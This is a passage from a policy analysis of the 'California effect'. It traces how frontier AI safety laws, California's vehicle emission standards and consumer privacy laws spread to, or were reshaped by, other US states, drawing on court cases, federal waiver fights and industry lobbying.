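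The attorney general's power to sue also gives companies a reason to promise less in their compliance frameworks, which are binding. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have kept a voluntary policy alongside the compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) says its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If OpenAI broke one of those promises, the attorney general probably could not sue it for departing from its compliance framework, though the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply.

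Other duties were largely new, such as reporting incidents to a state agency and sending it regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. Those reports are confidential and go only to states with such laws, so officials in Ohio don't receive them, even if the company's practice is the same there.

### Where the effect could stop

The evidence so far is about disclosure, which costs companies very little to extend from one state to all fifty. Limits on what a model may do for its users would be different, because a company can often apply them only in the places that require them. In May 2022 Meta switched off some face filters and avatars in Texas and Illinois, which restrict the collection of facial data, and left them on elsewhere. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's privacy regulator intervened.

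Suppose a state with 12% of a company's users banned an AI feature that earns $200 million a year nationwide. Removing the feature everywhere would cost the company $200 million. Removing it only in that state would cost $24 million, plus perhaps $5 million to check where users are. The company would remove it only there, and users in other states would notice no change.

A rule about how a company trains or secures a model could be as hard to apply in only one state as a framework and as expensive as a ban, so the company might move its training, fight the rule in court or accept it nationwide. None of the three laws tests this, because they let developers set their own safeguards.

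A different objection is that nationwide practice could stop other states from legislating. Ohio's residents can already read the frameworks, and they benefit if a developer secures its models properly, so a legislator there might reasonably spend the session on something else. In Virginia Gray's S-curve model, this would lower *L*, the number of states that ever adopt the policy. The California effect would then have raised standards across the country while keeping the number of state laws low.

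Vogel's argument suggests the opposite. Developers that already comply with one law have less reason to oppose a second and may want it to bind their rivals. OpenAI, for example, wants Congress to build a national framework on what its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls the "emerging consensus" in the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discusses this strategy as "reverse federalism". But a company that gets a single federal rule doesn't need more states, such as Ohio, to pass laws.

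Illinois is the only available test, and it weakly supports Vogel. Its governor signed SB 315 after both Anthropic and OpenAI had published their compliance frameworks, so the firms' nationwide practice did not stop the state from legislating. Illinois also added the audit requirement, and later states may find it easier to justify a law if they can add something of their own.

### The constitutional limit

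In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the pork industry challenged California's ban on pork from the offspring of closely confined sows, arguing that the Constitution forbids a state rule that changes what firms do in other states. Californians eat about 13% of the pork sold in the United States. Processors cut up each pig and sell the parts to buyers in several states, so the producers said it was impractical to keep pork for California separate and that most farmers would have to change their pens. They estimated that this would raise farmers' costs by 9.2%.

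The producers did not claim that California favoured its own farmers. They argued first that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, pointed out that many ordinary state laws, including tax and consumer protection laws, have such effects.

The producers also argued that the burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed any benefit to California. They lost five to four, and the majority did not agree on why. Gorsuch and two colleagues thought judges had no way to weigh a financial cost against a moral objection to cruelty. Four justices, again including Gorsuch, thought the producers had failed to show a substantial burden. But the four dissenters and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, a majority of the Court, thought the producers had plausibly described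 one. Barrett voted for California because she agreed that judges could not weigh the cost against the moral objection.

The frontier AI laws look fairly safe under this decision. They treat developers from every state alike, and publishing a framework costs much less than rebuilding barns. A stricter law would be easier to challenge. If a state required developers to train their models differently, the developers could argue, as the pork producers did, that they make one product for the whole country and that the state was therefore imposing its choice on everyone. Because a model is hard to split by state, the rule would be more likely to take effect nationwide, but the companies would also find it easier to show a burden. A court could weigh the risk of mass deaths more easily than a moral objection, which might help either side depending on the evidence.

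Gorsuch's opinion left open the narrower question of whether a state may directly regulate transactions that have no connection to it. New York's law avoids this problem because it applies only to models with some connection to New York. California's law has no similar clause, but courts usually presume that a state statute does not reach conduct entirely outside the state. A court would probably have to decide the question only if a developer trained its model outside California and turned away every Californian customer.

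## States that adopt California's vehicle standards

The California effect got its name from vehicle emissions, where other states have put California's rules into their own law. By April 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). Federal law determines which states may copy these standards and requires the copies to be exact. Congress can also withdraw that permission, as it did for three of the standards in June 2025.

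### Sections 209 and 177

California regulated car exhaust before the federal government did. In 1967 Congress barred the states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, which spared carmakers a patchwork of state rules. California's members of Congress won an exception, which is now in Section 209 of the Clean Air Act. It offers a waiver of the ban to any state that had adopted its own exhaust standards before 30 March 1966, and only California had.

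To use the exception, California first writes a standard and determines that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones. It then applies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which invites public comment and holds a hearing. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds one of three faults:

- California's determination was arbitrary.
- California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
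- The standards conflict with the part of the Act that requires federal standards to be feasible and to give carmakers enough time.

California can't enforce a standard until the EPA grants it a waiver. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 100 requests since 1967, of which the EPA refused one, in 2008. The EPA also withdrew one waiver, in 2019. Both decisions concerned greenhouse gases from cars, and the next administration reversed each one.

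Section 177 extends the exception to other states. Congress enacted it in 1977 and expanded it in 1990, though the Congressional Research Service dates it to 1990. A state qualifies if it has a federally approved plan for cleaning up areas with unhealthy air, and it does not need the EPA's approval for each standard. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas* requires the state's standards to be identical to California standards that have a waiver, and both states must adopt them at least two years before the model year begins.

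California adopted Advanced Clean Cars II, its plan to phase out new petrol cars, in August 2022. Under EPA regulations, a model year can begin as early as 2 January of the preceding calendar year, so the 2026 model year could begin in January 2025. The two-year rule therefore gave states only until the start of January 2023 to adopt the plan for 2026 models. Massachusetts, New York, Oregon, Vermont and Washington met that deadline. States that acted later in 2023 had to start with 2027 models.

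### Why a copy can't be weaker or stricter

Suppose the federal limit on some pollutant is 50 milligrams per mile and California's is 30. Another state can adopt 30 or leave the federal limit in place. It can't choose a looser limit than California's, such as 40, or a stricter one, such as 20. If California later tightens its limit to 25, a state that keeps 30 no longer has an identical standard, so it has to adopt 25 or go back to 50.

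The last paragraph of Section 177, which Congress added in 1990, also bars states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the federal and the California versions. Manufacturers therefore never have to design for more than two standards, however many states adopt California's. Mondaq's *Clearing The Air*, an article on the current litigation, calls the two versions "federal cars" and "California cars".

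A state that copies a California standard can't keep it after California drops it, as New York found in the 1990s. California had required that 2% of the cars large manufacturers sold there from the 1998 model year produce no exhaust emissions, and New York copied the requirement. In 1996 California dropped it for the 1998 to 2002 models because battery cars weren't ready, but New York tried to keep it. The carmakers sued, and in *American Automobile Manufacturers Association v. Cahill* (1998) a federal appeals court ruled against the state because its standard was no longer identical to one of California's.

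The identity rule keeps the wording of the standards uniform, but states can still do less than California. They can adopt one standard without another, as Pennsylvania did when it adopted the exhaust limits but not the zero-emission requirement. They can also adopt a standard for only some model years. Colorado, Delaware and New Mexico adopted Advanced Clean Cars II only through 2032, three years before it would have required every new car to be zero-emission or a plug-in hybrid. A governor can also postpone enforcement.

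### Who joined, and when

Other states have adopted California's standards in clusters. The table shows the first model year to which each state applied, or planned to apply, California's ordinary exhaust limits.

| First model year | States joining | Total, excluding California and DC |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 1995 | New York, Massachusetts | 2 |
| 2000 to 2001 | Vermont, Maine, Pennsylvania | 5 |
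| 2008 to 2009 | Connecticut, Rhode Island, New Jersey, Oregon, Washington | 10 |
| 2011 to 2014 | Maryland, Delaware | 12 |
| 2022 to 2026 | Colorado, Minnesota, Nevada, Virginia, New Mexico | 17 |

The District of Columbia adopted California's standards starting with the 2012 model year. Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* counts 19 adopters, apparently because it includes California.

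In 2015, a plot of these figures would have shown an S-curve that had flattened at 12 states. Five more states decided to join between 2018 and 2022. During those years the first Trump administration loosened the federal standards for cars, which widened the gap between them and California's and gave states that cared about emissions a new reason to switch. The number of states that will ever adopt a policy, *L* in Gray's model, can evidently change when federal policy does.

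Californians buy a little over a tenth of the country's new cars. California and the states that follow its standards account for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles, according to an estimate by California's air regulator cited by the Congressional Research Service. Grist reports that many carmakers have chosen to build all their vehicles to California's standards, as we would expect from the cost comparison in the previous section for a market this large.

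The prospect of more states adopting California's standards has also changed national ones. In the late 1990s carmakers agreed to sell cleaner cars across the country, and in return several north-eastern states agreed to hold off on California's programme for a few years. Ohio and Texas therefore got cleaner cars without adopting the programme.

The count falls as the rules become more demanding.

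| California rule | Followers in early 2025 | Share of the national market, with California |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exhaust limits for cars | 17 states and DC | 39.7% of new light-duty registrations |
| Advanced Clean Cars II (zero-emission cars) | 11 states and DC | about 30% of new cars |
| Advanced Clean Trucks (zero-emission trucks) | 10 states | at most 25.4% of new heavy-duty registrations |

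The last share is an upper limit because the Congressional Research Service's figure covers all Section 177 states, including some that never adopted the truck rule. In the 2018 model year, nine states followed California's earlier zero-emission requirement for cars, which succeeded the one New York fought over. Minnesota, Nevada and Virginia later adopted that requirement for 2025 models but did not adopt Advanced Clean Cars II.

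Five states adopted the truck rule in 2021, a year after California did, and ten had done so by the end of 2023. But manufacturers and dealers complained that buyers weren't ready for electric trucks. In April 2025 Massachusetts offered manufacturers two years of relief from the truck rule, and Maryland postponed penalties under its car and truck rules. Vermont paused enforcement in May. All three acted before the president signed the revocations, and Maryland and Massachusetts had Democratic governors. Followers couldn't change the text of the rules, but some were already loosening them in practice.

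### States that stayed out or left

All 17 states that followed California's standards in 2025 had voted for Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. The states that didn't include Michigan, Ohio and Kentucky, which build many cars, and Texas, the largest oil producer, so partisanship and local industry are hard to separate. Michigan, which voted for Biden, may have stayed out because of its carmakers. But Illinois, Hawaii and New Hampshire also voted for Biden and stayed out, so a Democratic majority isn't enough by itself to make a state adopt the standards.

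Adoption was less clearly partisan at first. New York adopted California's greenhouse gas standards in 2005 under Republican governor George Pataki. Florida's Republican governor, Charlie Crist, ordered the state to adopt them in 2007, though the legislature never ratified the rule. Arizona adopted the standards in 2008 under a Democratic governor and repealed them in 2012 under a Republican.

In 2021 Virginia's Democratic legislature and governor enacted a law directing the state's air board to adopt California's standards, starting with 2025 models. Republican Glenn Youngkin won the governorship that November and asked the legislature to repeal the law, but Democrats in the state senate blocked the repeal. In June 2024 he announced that Virginia would stop following California's standards at the end of the year. His attorney general had concluded that the 2021 law covered only the older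 California programme and did not require the state to follow its successor, Advanced Clean Cars II. Supporters of the law disagreed. The Congressional Research Service still lists Virginia as a Section 177 state but notes the dispute over its legal status.

Maine and Connecticut, both with Democratic governors, had long followed California's vehicle standards but did not adopt the stricter Advanced Clean Cars II. Connecticut's governor withdrew the proposal in late 2023 when it lacked the votes in a legislative committee, and Maine's environmental board voted against adoption in 2024. Both states kept the older standards.

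### The revocations of June 2025

In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress three waivers that the Biden administration had granted for Advanced Clean Cars II, Advanced Clean Trucks, and a rule limiting nitrogen oxides from truck engines. Congress voted to cancel them, and Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June.

Congress used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that allows it to cancel a federal agency's recent rules. Senators can't block a resolution under the act by prolonging debate, so it needs a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most contested bills need. Once a rule is canceled, the agency can't issue a substantially similar one unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. According to Jenner & Block's *California Vehicle Waiver* (2025), the first Trump administration used the procedure against 16 federal rules, and applying it to waivers was new.

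The procedure covers rules, which set policy for the future, but not orders, which decide particular requests. The EPA had always treated waivers as orders, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, agreed. So did the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, but Congress used the procedure on the waivers anyway.

Section 177 allows a state to copy only standards "for which a waiver has been granted". When California lost its waivers, every state that had copied the standards lost the legal basis for them at the same time, without its legislature having to repeal anything. Nearly a dozen other states had planned to follow the zero-emission car rule, according to the Sierra Club's *What Will Happen if Republicans Revoke California’s Clean Air Act Waiver?*.

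California and a coalition of other states sued on the day Trump signed the repeal, arguing that Congress used a procedure that does not apply to waivers. The EPA responded that "California lost a vote in Congress," according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California’s Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025). The government also has a strong technical defence, because the Congressional Review Act limits what courts may review and an earlier appeals court ruling applied that limit. *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that, at a hearing in February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam said some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge" because of that ruling. He also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted, according to California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*.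 The case was still open in September 2026, and the three waivers remained revoked.

For trucks, California also turned to an agreement with manufacturers, who promised in 2023 to meet the state's standards whether or not it kept the legal authority to impose them. Four of them, including Daimler and Volvo, later sued to get out of the agreement. In October 2026 the Trump administration urged a federal judge to strike down the state's continued enforcement (Chiem 2026, *Feds Say Calif. 'Clean Trucks' Pact Usurps Emissions Rules*). Companies' promises to follow a state's rules are less dependable once the state can no longer impose those rules.

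### Older waivers and greenhouse gases

In February 2026 the EPA repealed the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and their legal basis, the 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health. California's older standards then became the main limit on greenhouse gases from new cars in California and the states that had copied them.

The administration attacked those too. In March the Justice Department sued to stop Advanced Clean Cars I, the programme that began with 2015 models. The suit relies on a 1975 law that reserves fuel economy standards to the federal government. Limits on carbon dioxide overlap with those standards because a petrol car can cut its carbon dioxide emissions only by burning less fuel. In June the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, some far older than the three in the first group. They are the greenhouse gas waiver of 2009, the original Advanced Clean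 Cars I waiver, its reinstatement in 2022 and a waiver for garden equipment (Aber, Freedhoff and colleagues, 2026, *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers to Congress*). If Congress cancelled them, carmakers would face no federal or state limit on greenhouse gases from exhaust (Guillén, 2026, *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw*).

This time California sued before Congress voted. On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell, in Washington, required the EPA to treat the waivers as orders again. She later extended the ruling to two more waivers, for rules on ships in port and on harbour boats. But she acknowledged that a court cannot stop Congress from voting (Los Angeles Times, *California rules on air pollution from ships under challenge*, 2026). The House voted to cancel the two harbour waivers in mid-September, by 216 to 211 and 214 to 208 (Random Lengths News, *Congress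 Aims To Repeal Harbor Clean Air Rules*, 2026). The Senate followed on 3 December, by 51 to 46 and 50 to 39, and sent both resolutions to Trump (Ship & Bunker, *US Senate Votes to Roll Back California's Shore Power Rules*, 2026).

These harbour rules matter less to other states than the car standards do, but the votes show how closely support for California's authority follows party lines. On a motion the day before to take up the ship resolution, Republicans voted 51 to 2 in favour and no Democrat voted for it (Incumbent's *Motion to Proceed to S.J. Res. 209* (2026)). Neither harbour resolution got the 60 votes that an ordinary contested bill needs in the Senate, and both passed the House by margins of five and six votes.

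The rules for cars were still unsettled at the end of 2026. Howell's order protected the older waivers, but the administration had appealed, arguing that she had intruded on Congress's authority (Goldberg 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*). California was still enforcing Advanced Clean Cars I. According to Grist, the older standards no longer require carmakers to cut emissions further each year, though they may prevent backsliding.

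The November elections reduced the risk of more cancellations. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027 and were projected to hold 258 in the House, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. That should be enough to stop new resolutions, but not to restore the lost waivers over a veto. Congress revoked the waivers by simple majority with a willing president, whereas overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber (67 senators and 290 representatives, if all are present). Legislation would be unnecessary if the courts held that Congress never validly removed the waivers.

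### Where frontier AI differs

No federal statute prohibits states from regulating frontier developers, so California needed no waiver for SB 53, and New York and Illinois needed no permission to copy it. Any state can adopt a similar law, whatever its air quality or history. Congress can't cancel these laws through the Congressional Review Act, because there is no federal decision to disapprove. It would have to pass a law that overrides them. The later section on federal action examines the attempts to do so.

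Congress expressly authorised states to adopt California's vehicle standards, so a manufacturer can hardly argue that doing so violates the constitutional limits on state interference with trade. New York and Illinois would have to defend their AI laws without such authorisation.

When Oregon's car standards match California's word for word, the match shows only that Oregon obeyed Section 177. But New York could have defined a frontier developer however it liked, so its use of California's definition is evidence of influence. States can also make their AI laws stricter or looser than California's. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and Illinois's yearly audit both go beyond what California requires, and a rule like Section 177 would prohibit them. A state could instead copy California's text but give developers 30 days to report an incident rather than 15, whereas Section 177 stops a state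 from loosening an emission limit in the same way.

The list of states that have adopted California's vehicle standards is only a rough guide to which states might regulate frontier AI. Massachusetts and Michigan both had frontier AI bills pending in mid-2026, but only Massachusetts is on the list. Illinois, the third state to pass a frontier AI law, had not adopted the vehicle standards by 2025. Illinois's AI law costs far less to comply with than a zero-emission vehicle mandate and affects far fewer companies, so a legislature unwilling to adopt California's vehicle standards might well adopt a similar AI law. If later frontier AI laws dictate how developers train or release models, the record on vehicle standards suggests that fewer states will adopt them.

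## How state privacy laws converged on Virginia's version rather than California's

Federal law requires states that adopt California's car standards to copy them exactly, but no such rule applies to consumer privacy. Most states with consumer privacy laws have chosen a weaker model than California's. By November 2026, 23 states had a comprehensive privacy law, meaning one that covers personal data in most industries, according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026). The CCIA, or Computer & Communications Industry Association, is a trade group whose members include Google and Apple. California enacted the first of these laws in 2018. Most of the others are based on a bill that failed in Washington State and that Virginia enacted in 2021, after an Amazon lobbyist supplied the first draft.

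### How California got its law

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) began as a ballot initiative. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid to collect signatures for a measure that would have let Californians see what data companies held on them, stop its sale and sue over violations. It qualified for the November 2018 ballot. California's legislature can't easily amend a law passed by voters, so legislators and technology companies both preferred an ordinary statute. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable bill by 28 June, the last day he could withdraw it. The legislature wrote and passed the CCPA in about a week, and the governor signed it on the deadline.

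Mactaggart gave up most of the right to sue in this bargain. Californians can sue only over certain data breaches, and the state enforces the rest of the law. In 2020 he returned with a second initiative, the California Privacy Rights Act, which about 56% of voters approved. It created an agency that deals only with privacy and closed a loophole in the definition of "sale" that had let companies share data for advertising. *State of Privacy 2025* (2025), a report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, points out that the initiative also prevents the legislature from weakening the law. Both groups campaign for stricter privacy laws.

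### From Washington to Virginia

Washington's legislature considered its own privacy bill in 2019, using the vocabulary of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had taken effect the year before. In both, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund report that lobbyists for Amazon, Comcast and Microsoft pressed legislators to weaken the bill.

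The bill failed year after year, mainly because the two chambers disagreed over whether to include a private right of action, which would let people sue over violations. In 2021 the state senate passed a version without one by 48 to 1, with Microsoft as a major backer, according to *Inside One State's Fierce Battle Over Online Privacy* from Wild West, a newsletter on technology politics. When a later version let people sue, technology lobbyists turned against the bill en masse (Wild West's *For it now against it*).

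By then Virginia had enacted a law closely resembling the Washington bill. Dave Marsden, the state senator who sponsored it, said that an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft, according to *Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation* (2022), an investigation by the technology news site The Markup. Microsoft also contributed to the draft, according to The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (2021), which cited earlier reporting by the news site Protocol. While Virginia's legislators were still considering the bill, the digital rights group EFF had pointed out that it drew on Washington's.

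Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, a 2021 investigation that drew on confidential company documents, reported that Amazon had increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over five years before the bill passed. Amazon said the story relied on early, incomplete drafts of documents, according to Business Insider's *Former Biden aide helped Amazon kill off dozens of privacy laws nationwide*. Marsden gave his account in an interview, so it doesn't depend on those documents.

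Virginia's legislature passed the bill in about six weeks, and the governor signed it in March 2021. Consumer groups had asked for significant changes. Consumer Federation of America's *Virginia Legislature, Ignoring Consumer Groups, Steamrolls Bad Privacy Bill toward Enactment* (2021) proposed renaming the bill the "business data protection act". Marsden defended the bill by saying that nobody else had been trying to write anything.

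### How other states varied the text

Colorado enacted its privacy law in July 2021. It kept most of Virginia's structure but gave its attorney general the power to write detailed regulations and required companies to honour universal opt-out signals. These are browser settings, such as Global Privacy Control, that send every website a person visits a request not to sell their data. Without such a signal, people have to opt out one company at a time.

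In 2020, Connecticut's senate majority leader, Bob Duff, introduced a bill that would have let people sue. He faced a room full of lobbyists at its public hearing, and the bill died twice. He then supported a version of Virginia's text, as The Markup reported in 2021. The law Connecticut passed in 2022 requires companies to honour opt-out signals but does not let the attorney general write regulations.

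Utah's law began with a phone call in late 2019, when a lawyer for technology companies in California told state senator Kirk Cullimore how burdensome his clients found the CCPA. The lawyer sent him simpler language, which Cullimore introduced as a bill. The Markup found that five large technology companies registered 23 lobbyists in Utah during the sessions when legislators considered the bill. The final law, passed in 2022, covers only businesses with revenue of at least $25 million.

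The next table compares six of the laws as they stood at the start of 2026. A right to cure lets a company avoid a penalty by fixing a violation within a set time after the state points it out. Sensitive data usually includes health, religion, biometric identifiers and precise location.

| State | Consent or opt-out | Data minimisation: companies may collect what they need for | Universal opt-out signals | Right to cure | Private right of action | Regulator |
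|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Opt-out, with a right to limit use of sensitive data | purposes that consumers expect or have agreed to | Required | Ended in 2023 | Data breaches only | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Virginia | Opt-out, but consent for sensitive data | any purpose they disclose | Not required | 30 days, permanent | None | Attorney general |
| Colorado | Opt-out, but consent for sensitive data | any purpose they disclose | Required | Expired at the end of 2024 | None | Attorney general and district attorneys |
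| Connecticut | Opt-out, but consent for sensitive data | any purpose they disclose | Required | Expired at the end of 2024 | None | Attorney general |
| Utah | Opt-out, even for sensitive data | (no rule) | Not required | 30 days, permanent | None | Attorney general |
| Maryland | Opt-out, but no sale of sensitive data | the product or service the consumer requested | Required, on the usual reading | 60 days, until April 2027 | None | Attorney general |

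These laws differ more on data minimisation than on anything else in the table. Suppose a recipe app records which other apps are on a user's phone. Virginia allows this if the company's privacy policy says that it builds advertising profiles, because the list of apps is useful for that purpose. Maryland doesn't allow it, because the company doesn't need the list to show someone a recipe.

### Why states copied the second law

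The 23 laws came in bursts. After California, two states passed laws in 2021, two in 2022, seven in 2023 and seven in 2024. None did in 2025, but adoption had not levelled off, because Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed laws in the first half of 2026. Counts differ by one because some trackers, such as JD Supra's *A New Era of Comprehensive Privacy Laws* (2026), include Florida, whose law applies only to companies with over $1 billion in revenue.

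The spread was also bipartisan. Twelve of the 23 states voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and 11 for Donald Trump, whereas every state that followed California's car standards in 2025 had voted for Biden. Virginia's weaker text probably made this easier, since Republican legislators could support a privacy law without copying California or upsetting local businesses.

Virginia's version became the template partly because companies needed a privacy law they could support. After 2018 they could hardly oppose such laws everywhere, and Congress had not passed the single federal law that many of them wanted. Virginia gave them an enacted law to promote. The Markup reviewed the records of 31 states that had considered privacy bills since 2021 and counted 445 lobbyists and firms working for five large technology companies and two of their trade groups. One of the groups, the State Privacy and Security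 Coalition, asked Hawaii's legislators to drop their bill because it differed too much from Virginia's. Another trade group, the Internet Association, urged Minnesota to "mirror" Virginia.

Companies also had a reason to care about the wording of each state's law, because they can apply many privacy rules one state at a time. Some websites look up a visitor's location from their IP address and honour opt-out signals only in states that require it. A Colorado resident visiting Atlanta could therefore lose the protection while there, since Georgia has no such law. Senator Ron Wyden asked the attorneys general of 11 states to discourage this practice, according to National Law Review's *Adding to the Count* (2026). In terms of the space heater example, the cost of keeping two versions (*D*) is low, so California's rules don't automatically reach everyone and a weaker law elsewhere saves companies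 money.

The text's European vocabulary also helped. A company that had prepared for the GDPR knew which of its contracts were with processors, and it could reuse much of that work for a law built on the same terms. The CCPA uses its own terms, including "businesses", "service providers" and "households". It is also harder to copy because much of its detail is in regulations. A state without a privacy agency would have to create one or change the provisions that depend on one.

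Finally, legislators like to cite a law that another state has enacted. Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator in Kentucky, promoted a stronger bill for several years before Kentucky passed a version of Virginia's law. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund quote his testimony that everyone told him to follow Virginia but "no one could explain why Virginia was the model". This is close to pure imitation in Shipan and Volden's sense. Legislators had little chance to learn from results, because Virginia's law took effect only in January 2023, after Utah and Connecticut had passed theirs.

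After Connecticut passed its law, lobbyists promoted that version in Democratic states and the weaker Virginia version in Republican ones. A lobbyist told Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator in Montana, that the Connecticut version would be too difficult for companies. Zolnikov then heard the same lobbyist tell Maryland's legislators that the industry would be happy with that version, and he strengthened his bill.

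Much of this evidence comes from groups that want stricter laws, including Issue One, a political reform group whose *Data Privacy Report* (2026) examines lobbying in seven states. The Markup concedes that weak disclosure rules make it impossible to measure how much difference the lobbying made. But the legislators who described it come from both parties and several states, and their accounts are very similar. These accounts also show who brought the text to the state, which text-reuse scores do not.

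### Grades and the case for uniformity

EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded 19 of the laws in January 2025. Out of 100 points, they gave up to 22 for government enforcement and the power to write regulations, 14 for a private right of action, 14 for data minimisation, 12 for limits on secondary uses of data, and 12 for rules on profiling and risk assessments. The remaining 26 covered definitions, discrimination, manipulative design, data security and individual rights. A law could gain extra points, such as ten for an independent privacy agency, or lose points for broad exemptions.

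| Grade | States and scores |
|---|---|
| B | California 69, Maryland 52 |
| C | Colorado 42, New Jersey 36, Minnesota 34, Oregon 31, Delaware 30 |
| D | Connecticut 22, New Hampshire 22, Montana 20 |
| F | Rhode Island 18, Texas 15, Kentucky 14, Nebraska 14, Indiana 11, Virginia 11, Tennessee 6, Utah 6, Iowa 4 |

No state earned an A, and the groups gave California a B+ for a score of 69. A year earlier, they had given failing grades to six of 14 laws, according to LexisNexis (2025), so the share of failing grades rose from 43% to 47%.

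The criteria reflect what the two groups want from a privacy law. Rights to see, correct and delete one's data, which are central to Virginia's law, earn at most six points, so a law built around them was bound to get a failing grade. Someone who thought private lawsuits did more harm than good would drop the 14 points for them, which would slightly narrow the gap between California and Virginia. The scores also cover only what the laws require, not whether an attorney general has ever brought a case.

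The seven laws passed in 2023 score an average of 17 points, and the seven passed in 2024 average 27. Much of this increase may reflect which states happened to act each year rather than states learning to write stronger laws. Five of the 2024 states had voted for Biden, compared with two of the 2023 states. Excluding California, laws in states that voted for Biden average 30 points, and those in states that voted for Trump average 11.

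The industry's main argument is that different laws are expensive to follow. Jones reports that CCIA wants one national framework and says that differences in definitions, exemptions and consent rules raise costs for businesses that operate nationwide. TechNet, another trade group, warned Minnesota in 2024 that each new concept or definition could also confuse consumers. This is a real problem for a small online shop that has to work out which of 23 laws apply to it, but the legal scholar Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, finds more similarities than differences among the laws.

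The argument also supports uniform wording more than weak duties. Maryland started from much the same text as Connecticut, then added strict limits on collection and a ban on selling sensitive data. A company can reuse its definitions in Maryland but has to change what it collects. EPIC and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, have since written a model bill that builds on Connecticut's law and strengthens it, evidently because they thought improving the industry's template would be easier than replacing it.

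A national law might settle the matter, but bipartisan bills failed in Congress in 2022 and 2024, and Quinlan (*Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026) found little prospect of one passing that year.

### Later strengthening

Several states have made their privacy laws stricter since passing them, which suggests that the weak template did not lock them in. Connecticut, which had passed over California's general privacy law, added protections for health data and for minors in 2023. *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026) reports that in 2026 the state also banned the sale of location data and adopted rules that mirror California's Delete Act for data brokers, which are companies that trade in personal data. The Delete Act lets Californians tell every registered broker to delete their data with a single request.

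Delaware also tightened its law in 2026. It will apply to companies that handle the data of as few as 10,000 consumers, which the governor's office says is the lowest threshold in the country (WGMD's *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents And Businesses*). Companies will be able to sell sensitive data only if the sale is strictly necessary for something the consumer requested. This limit passed despite opposition from the advertising industry (MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026)).

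Some laws became stricter without another vote because their cure periods had end dates. Colorado and Connecticut set those dates when they wrote the cure periods, so companies would have needed new legislation to keep them. Vermont did the same in 2026, with a 60-day cure period that ends in June 2029. This technique is useful for legislators who can't pass a strict law at once. Illinois's frontier AI law similarly delays its audit duty until 2028.

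Amendments to older state privacy laws, rather than new laws, have raised the highest standard that a national company has to meet. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) describes the four new laws of 2026 as largely following the familiar framework. Oklahoma's has a 30-day cure period and counts an exchange of data as a sale only if money changes hands, according to National Law Review's *Oklahoma Joins Comprehensive State Privacy Law Landscape* (2026). Louisiana and Vermont require consumers to consent twice before certain sales, but otherwise the four laws add few demands that companies don't already face elsewhere.

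The private right of action has hardly spread. Vermont's legislature passed a bill that included one in 2024, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it and the state senate fell a few votes short of overriding the veto. The trade groups had worked with local organisations, including the state's grocers and ski resorts, to oppose the bill. The law that Scott signed in June 2026 leaves enforcement entirely to the attorney general (National Law Review, *Vermont Makes 23*, 2026). Eight years after California passed its law, no comprehensive state law gives people a general right to sue over violations.

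Narrower privacy bills have had more success. Washington's comprehensive bill kept failing, but in 2023 the state passed the My Health, My Data Act, which covers health data that federal medical privacy law leaves out and lets people sue. New Jersey's 2026 law on children's privacy allows courts to award injured minors $5,000 per violation (Blank Rome, *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download*, 2026). But New York's attempt at a health privacy law failed.

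California both strengthened and weakened its privacy rules in 2026. It extended the right to delete to data that a business got from third parties. But after thousands of lawsuits, it stopped individuals from suing over some kinds of website tracking under an older wiretapping law (National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026)). Newsom vetoed a ban on selling sensitive data, calling it "a step too far" (Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*). Maryland, which began with the industry's template, is now stricter than California on such sales.

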